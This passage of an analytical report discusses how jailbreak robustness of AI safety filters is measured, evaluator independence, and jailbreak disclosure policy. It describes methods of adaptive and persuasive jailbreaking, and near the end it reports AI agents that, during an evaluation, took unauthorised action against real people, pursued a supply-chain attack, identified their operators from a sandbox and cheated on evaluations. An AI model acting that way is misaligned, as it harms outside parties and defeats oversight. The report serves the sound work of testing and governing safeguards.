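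The scoring is another source of uncertainty. A response counted as a success only if three automated scorers, all using the same small model, agreed. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the scorers had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Timm and colleagues argue that the comparison between models still holds despite these errors, which is probably true. But with that many misses, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% bar.

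In biology, the scorers missed a third of the successes, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67% and not count as a universal jailbreak. The misses must vary from attack to attack, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. The miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown because the hand-checked responses, which came from earlier versions, contained no successes.

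### A study that calls the same model breakable

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), appears to contradict this result. It covers both models and Fable 5.1, and concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

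The two teams were measuring different things.

| | Timm and colleagues | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed in advance | Mostly rewritten for each request, often in response to refusals |
| What counts as success | One attack works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject | The model answers one request |
| Subjects | Weapons and cyberattacks | Ten categories, from hate speech and fraud to cybersecurity and child safety |
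| Judges | Three scorers using one model, checked against 600 human labels | Five models from five companies, with at least four in agreement and no large human check |
| Result for Fable 5 | 0 of 1,500 attacks | 426 of 15,652 attempts, or 2.7% |

The last figure pools the two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three models. One tries variations of the wording and keeps the best, and the other rewords the request once to make it persuasive. The same attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1.

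Most of the apparent conflict over Fable 5 comes from which topics were tested. Franco's attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time in cybersecurity, where Anthropic runs a strict filter, and 21.7% of the time on misinformation. The misinformation result is a fair criticism of the assistant, but not of its filters for weapons and hacking.

Opus 4.8 shows how the success criterion affects the conclusion. One of Franco's adaptive methods got answers to 18.5% of cybersecurity requests, although no attack in FAR.AI's test was universal in that domain. An attacker who would accept any of several hundred harmful answers has a good chance of getting one, so "reliably breakable" fits that case. It doesn't fit the case of an attacker who needs eight particular answers, because with an 18.5% chance at each, they would almost never get all eight unless success on one made success on the others much more likely.

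Refusals complicate the comparison further. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to about 44% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the search method had similar success rates against both, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under that attack came largely from answering less often. This is a useful explanation, but excluding refusals gives a filter no credit for the attacks it blocks. The requests that Fable 5 answered may also have been milder than the ones it didn't.

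Leaving out the empty replies changed little for persuasive rewording. The rates were 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The newest model looks by far the weakest, but some of the difference may come from a better attacker, because Franco switched attacking models before testing it and hasn't repeated the Fable 5 tests with the new attacker.

### Rules for a stronger test

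Testers should keep their attacks from the people who tune the filter, and retire each set once the developer has seen the results. Otherwise the next test partly measures how well the filter has learned the old attacks, a problem known as test-set reuse. MLCommons, a group that builds AI benchmarks, instead uses publicly known attacks in its jailbreak benchmark and measures how much worse a system performs under them. That works as a minimum requirement, but developers can train on every attack in it. Testers also have to keep some whole techniques secret, because retiring individual prompts isn't enough. FAR.AI's generator could produce 1,000 new combinations a day for more than 250 years, but a filter trained on the 67 building blocks would have an advantage against all of them.

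Every repair should be tested with a new round of adaptive attacks, because fixed attacks alone can make the repaired filter look far stronger than it is. In Franco's study, adaptive search worked on Opus 4.8 in 8.5% of attempts, 50 times the 0.17% rate for fixed disguises. Several people or teams should each start afresh, knowing what changed but not sharing notes. On Kaur's illustrative rates of 90% and 10%, three failed campaigns would cut the odds that the filter is weak more than 700-fold. The old filter is a convenient positive control.

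Pass marks have to be set in writing before anyone sees a result, or testers will be tempted to move them. Suppose a filter passes if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. That takes 299 independent attacks with no success, or 473 with at most one. A tester who gets one success in 299 may decide to run another 174 and pass the filter if they all fail. Each test is sound by itself, giving a filter that lets through exactly 1% of attacks a 5% chance of passing. Combining them this way raises that chance to about 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more.

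The definition of success also needs to be set in advance. In Franco's ranking, Fable 5.1 is the weakest model if at least three of the five judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two are enough. Davies counts a jailbreak as universal only if it consistently yields accurate information for a long harmful process, while Timm and colleagues didn't check accuracy. A developer who could choose between such definitions after the test could often pick one that gives the result they want.

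Testers should report recall together with the false positive rate. All 360 of FAR.AI's requests are harmful, so an assistant that refused every question would tie for first place on the leaderboard. Fable 5 achieved its rank with a filter that had just begun to flag more routine coding, and the ranking doesn't reflect those false positives. To measure the false positive rate, testers should send harmless requests on the same subjects to the same system in the same week.

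People also need to check the automated judges. Franco's panel judged responses that a first scorer had flagged. Its most lenient judge rated 66.5% of them harmful and its strictest only 20%. On an earlier panel of three, the most lenient judge had rated 99–100% of them harmful and, by Franco's account, effectively decided the vote alone. Checkers should read whole responses, because about a fifth of the successes that Franco's panel confirmed opened with a refusal, a warning or educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. They should also sample responses that the software rated harmless. Franco's panel saw only flagged responses, so it could remove false alarms but not find successes that the first scorer had missed. For technical subjects, some checkers should be specialists. FAR.AI had specialists review half of its requests, but its own red-teamers judged the answers.

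A result should name the exact system tested, because readers will otherwise apply it to a different one. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last for security among the models F5 added in August. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third, four places above Fable 5.1. Anyone who had concluded from the August ranking that Claude models were more secure than Grok models would have been wrong within months.

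Even a model's full name may not identify the filter that was tested. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in June 2026 and kept the name. FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its clean result applies to the retrained filter, not the one Amazon's researchers got past. AI4I first published its study in June, so its attacks on Fable 5 probably met the original filter. A useful label would give the filter's version and threshold, the model's reasoning setting, the type of account and the test dates. Developers would have to supply some of this, since an outside tester can't see when a filter or its threshold changes.

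## Terms for independent evaluation: access, independence, protection and disclosure

The developer usually decides how long outside testers have, what they can see and how much of the results others can read. Before the release of Astra, for example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

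Developers, legislators and independent researchers mostly agree that outsiders should test AI safeguards. They disagree about who should set the terms.

### Developers, legislators or anyone with an account

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4. Some run their own evaluations, some review the company's methods, and some are specialists who try the model on problems from their field. Developers' best argument for arranging such tests themselves is that they can give invited testers access they would never give the public. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions of the models and let it read the safety monitor's reasoning. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement and the training of its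 filters in response. When CAISI found two new ways to attack ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

The argument for a law is that developers have far more bargaining power than evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that insists on four weeks may lose the work to a less demanding rival, or the developer may launch without it. Even a government body is in this position. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could withdraw. Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluation and to say how extensive it must be. If every evaluator had a right to four weeks, none would lose a contract by asking for them. But developers might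 then offer no more than the legal minimum.

Open researchers, who have no tie to the developer, need no contract and can ask questions that the developer would never pay anyone to ask. Commissioned and legally required tests both start from a list of risks, and that list may well omit a filter's worst blind spot. At an October 2024 workshop, described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But open researchers have the least access, since they can use only the product, and the developer can close their accounts.

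The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to outside evaluation in general. Its author, who worries about human extinction, thinks these evaluations have ended up helping the AI companies. That objection is fair for a four-day test that a company can mention in its launch documents, but less convincing for AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards, which led to fixes.

The three arrangements can coexist. A law can set minimum terms for the tests that developers arrange, but neither arrangement replaces people who investigate without being asked.

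### What each kind of access can show

A tester with an ordinary account sends prompts and sees answers or refusals. Only this kind of test covers everything a customer encounters, including account checks and ordinary bugs. If the developer doesn't know about the test, as in GAO's audit, it can also show whether monitoring detects anything. But the tester can't tell from a refusal which layer blocked the attack or how close the attack came to passing.

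Testers need access to filter scores because an ordinary account doesn't show how close an attack came to getting through. Suppose two filters each block all 200 of a tester's attacks at a threshold of 0.5. The first scores every attack at least 0.9, while the second scores 60 of them between 0.50 and 0.54. From an ordinary account, the two look identical. If customers then complain about refusals and the developer raises the threshold to 0.55, the first filter still blocks every attack, but the second lets 60 through, and its recall on this set falls from 100% to 70%. A tester who had seen the scores could have warned the developer.

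Testers can answer some questions only with a version of the system that has layers switched off. With the filter off, for example, they can repeat Zhang and colleagues' check on how much the filter contributes. Testing a helpful-only model shows what an attacker gains by getting past every layer. Anthropic and the US government lacked that measurement when they argued about Fable 5.

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
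|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, without notice | What a customer can get, and whether monitoring reacts | Which layer stopped a failed attack |
| Filter scores | How narrowly the filter blocks an attack, and where its blind spots lie | How long an attacker without scores would need |
| Filter switched off | How much the filter adds to the model's own refusals | How the finished product behaves |
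| Helpful-only model | What an attacker gains by beating every layer | How hard it is to beat them |

Deep access can also make a filter look weaker than it is if testers report only how long a jailbreak took them with that access. A tester who can see the filter's score can reword a prompt until the score drops, so a jailbreak that took the tester five hours might take an outsider fifty, or the outsider might never find it. It makes sense to search for weaknesses with the scores visible first, then have a second team measure how long it takes to get past the filter using ordinary accounts and no notes from the first team.

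Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Some evaluators would rather start much earlier, while the model is still training. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Safety filters are hard to test that early because the final filter and its threshold may not exist until shortly before launch. But if evaluators measured the model's capabilities during training, they could spend the last days before release on the safeguards.

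### Who pays, who picks the tests and who publishes

Realistic tests can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. An AI company dismissed this concern and suggested that its own model could find new flaws instead, but then the model under test would have supplied its own test questions.

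The developer is the obvious party to pay for the evaluation, but this creates a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an assessor may come to rely on one company's contracts, own shares in it or hope to work there later. They compare this with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

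The first embedded evaluation in the AI industry has a similar structure. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate its work from inside with access much like an employee's. Accenture also does business with another part of Anthropic, helping to get more companies to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. The relationship doesn't show that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic, but readers of its reports will have to wonder whether it did.

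Refusing payment from AI companies does not make an evaluator fully independent of them. METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it works with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products, and it has disclosed that both give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that hosts some of them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Excluding everyone with a friend at a developer would probably leave too few people who can do the work.

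A common fund would address evaluators' financial dependence on developers, but not their personal ties to them. Developers would pay into the fund, and an outside body would assign evaluators to models, so evaluators wouldn't lose their next contract over a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie cite the German inspection bodies known as TÜV as a precedent. These began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Evaluators would also need guaranteed access to models, because a developer could otherwise punish a critic by delaying access to its next one.

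Whoever picks the tests can decide the result without altering the data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, writes that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This leaves both timing and depth to the company under test. A developer that has spent a year on safeguards against biological weapons can ask for a test of that subject and truthfully publish a good score. A fairer arrangement would let the developer name the subjects that worry it and give the evaluator a fixed share of the time, perhaps half, to test anything else.

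The right to publish matters even more. Suppose a developer hires six competent red teams that work separately, and each has a 50% chance of breaking the filter in the time allowed. The chance that at least one team finds nothing is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%, so a developer that can choose which reports to release will nearly always have a clean one. The number of teams hired is therefore as important to publish as any single finding.

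Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". System cards often mention an outside result without explaining how the testers reached it, though some evaluators publish their full reports. OpenAI thinks an evaluation report should state the claim that the test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid. That is a good standard, but a report that meets it won't help the public if the developer keeps it private. An evaluator's contract should allow publication after a fixed delay, and let the developer remove working attacks and dangerous answers but not the conclusion.

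### Protection for people nobody invited

Testing for harmful answers usually breaks the product's rules, which is why Young tested no commercial filters. Researchers who test without the developer's permission can lose their accounts or, at worst, be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to protect people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Developers would make a legal promise not to sue them and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. Researchers need both, because protection from lawsuits doesn't help much if the developer closes their account before they finish testing.

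Developers can't easily tell researchers from attackers, because both send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers. That would work for academics but probably less well for hobbyists, who find many jailbreaks. A safe harbour also binds only the company that grants it, not prosecutors or other companies. Tests from an account that the developer has promised not to suspend can't show whether monitoring would have caught a real attacker, so covert tests would still be useful.

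*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group led by Longpre, extended the proposal. It called for a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. It also asked developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour. Because a flaw in one model often exists in others, it proposed shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

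Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes wide differences in how the largest developers handle jailbreak reports. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google relies on in-product reporting buttons with no field for describing a method. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal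 jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, though submissions are unpaid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because of the government's reaction to the Fable 5 bypass, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons. They also suggest that silence elsewhere may be partly due to legal risk, since a written record of a known flaw could help someone sue the developer for negligence. A safe harbour for researchers wouldn't remove that risk, because it protects the person who reports the flaw and not the company that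 receives the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper is a researcher whose report has gone unanswered, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. But anyone can check their account of what the programmes cover.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software bug

Software companies and security researchers settled on a compromise decades ago. The researcher reports a flaw privately, the company has a limited time, often a few months, to fix it, and then both can publish. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has passed reports to all affected companies and helped them agree on timing.

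In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how much of this carries over to AI, in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend that a developer:

- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success;
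- look for weaknesses itself and deal with them before opening the programme;
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

The agencies warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies also advise companies to have mature security and disclosure processes before starting a programme, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports they receive. The agencies also note that a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

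Fixing a jailbreak differs from fixing a software bug. A programmer can often trace a bug to particular lines of code, change them and run the exploit again. Nobody can trace a jailbreak this way, so the developer has to retrain the filter, which can introduce side effects and gaps. Software patches sometimes cause new faults too, but a programmer can usually find out why.

Retesting is also harder because the model writes a new answer each time, and an output filter may catch one version and miss the next. Suppose a reported jailbreak worked on 30% of attempts before a repair. If the repair did nothing, ten attempts in a row would still fail about 3% of the time, so ten failed attempts are decent evidence that the repair worked. If the jailbreak worked on only 5% of attempts, a useless repair would pass the same check about 60% of the time, and the tester would need 59 failed attempts in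 a row to reach the conventional 95% confidence. A report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the prompt.

AISI and the NCSC left open several questions that have no close equivalent in ordinary software, including how to judge severity without knowing where the model is in use, and what to do when an attack works on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug.

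An embargo of a few weeks may often be enough for a hosted assistant, because a repair reaches every user at once. This reasoning doesn't apply to downloaded models, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Non-disclosure agreements make coordination harder. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who finds an attack that works on four companies' models may be able to tell only the first company they report it to. Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they have fixed the filter, and to keep instructions for a weapon secret permanently, but neither reason justifies never disclosing that someone bypassed the filter.

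Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit the agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, allow a general account after a repair or a set period, and make exceptions for governments and other affected developers. In the longer term they propose an independent clearinghouse that would:

1. take in reports all year and check who is sending them;
2. grade each jailbreak by a published standard;
3. notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo;
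4. help the finder to publish afterwards, pay a bounty from a fund that developers support, and release figures on how long each developer took to repair its filters.

Security is the weak point of a body that holds working jailbreaks for every major model. It would be a very attractive target, and each developer it notifies adds more people who know the attack. It could reduce the danger by deleting full prompts once developers have fixed the flaws. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, is a first version of the reporting part. It sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's process, but it works only if the developers respond.

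### Turning test results into an argument

An outside report is easier to use if the developer has first said what its safeguards need to achieve. In February 2025 AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which ask a developer to work through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and on what assumptions.
2. Describe the full set of safeguards.
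3. Gather and document evidence that they are sufficient, including evidence that could count against them.
4. Plan how to reassess them after launch.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan together justify the decision to release.

Because of the first step, a company that has written that its filter should hold off a skilled amateur for 100 hours can't respond to a ten-hour jailbreak with the common excuse that it never expected to stop everyone. The fifth step lets outsiders challenge the reasoning as well as the filter, because they can accept every test result and still show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

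AISI's example safety case, from May 2025, applies similar thinking to a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a red team estimates how much effort getting past the safeguards takes. The developer uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers the effort would deter and how much the assistant would help the rest. After launch, the developer keeps updating the estimate and acts if the risk rises too far.

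Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 people a year want an assistant's help with a weapon. To get past its filter, 150 of them would spend up to 10 hours, 40 up to 100, and 10 up to 1,000. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, the filter deters 150 people. If someone then posts a working jailbreak that takes five minutes to copy, the filter deters almost nobody, although its score on the developer's own tests hasn't changed. The developer's estimate of how many people the filter deters stays accurate only as long as the developer hears about new jailbreaks promptly.

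Nobody knows the true values of those numbers. Red-teamers also differ from the people they stand in for, so their hours may be a poor guide to how long those people would take. The safety case is useful because it shows which guesses the decision depends on, but they remain guesses. In October 2024, AISI itself wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe.

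### What developers have to do now

Very little of this is compulsory yet, though the European Union comes closest to requiring it. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Developers that sign must carry out a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market, and lighter tests at other times.

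Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires independent external evaluators, with two exemptions, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer can skip them if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. NPR describes outside evaluation as something the AI Act recommends but doesn't require, which is consistent with the appendix because a developer can decline to sign the code and comply with the Act in another way. The second exemption could be easy to meet in a field of a few dozen organisations, particularly if a developer starts looking shortly before launch.

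Illinois has gone further on paper with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which makes it the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the company must hire an auditor every year and that the bill restricts the auditor's financial ties. The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

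However, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes. The auditor could presumably do this without red-teaming the filter, by confirming that the company had tested it as promised. Such an audit would still be useful because it would expose a company that skipped its own tests.

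California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. This would help developers and courts tell rigorous auditors from lenient ones, but the bill wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor.

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators, what access they will have or whom they will report to.

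Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will embed outside evaluators in the company, which is more than the accord asks. Anthropic has named Accenture, and in October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with safety assessors and would give details within weeks. An embedded evaluator could in principle see every retraining and every change of threshold, which no outside tester can. But embedded evaluators also learn a great deal from talking to staff, and staff at OpenAI may already be reluctant to talk. The company dismissed three employees that month on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. An evaluator whom employees avoid will miss things, however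 good the formal access is. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the employees and the company's secrets.

### What evaluators owe in return

Evaluators who ask for unguarded models take on some of the developer's responsibility for them, as AISI learned in 2026. That August, it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. A follow-up on 23 October examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services the target relies on.

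AISI had already seen signs that isolating an agent is difficult. In April it reported on an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running the test, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. The agent obtained leaked information but did not escape. However, an agent that knows so much about its surroundings is harder to contain. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it had reason to expect agents to look for ways around a test.

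To its credit, AISI disclosed the incident. On 1 October it described the security changes it had since made to its evaluations and the work still to do. A developer could fairly ask to see both before handing over another unguarded model. It could also ask who watches the agents while they run, how quickly that person can stop them, and who will warn the people affected if something gets out. Small non-profits will struggle to meet the standard these questions imply. They could run the riskiest tests in a shared, secure facility instead of each building one, provided the developer whose model is being tested doesn't own it.

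Most red-teaming of safety filters carries less risk than this, because the tester sends prompts and reads answers, and no agent acts on the outside world. The main danger is that the tester may end up with a working universal jailbreak and a folder of answers about weapons. Testers should store as little of that material as they can, encrypt what they keep and delete it once the developer has confirmed the repair. They should also publish their conflicts of interest, as AEF-1 calls for and METR does, since readers can't judge an evaluator's independence from its name.
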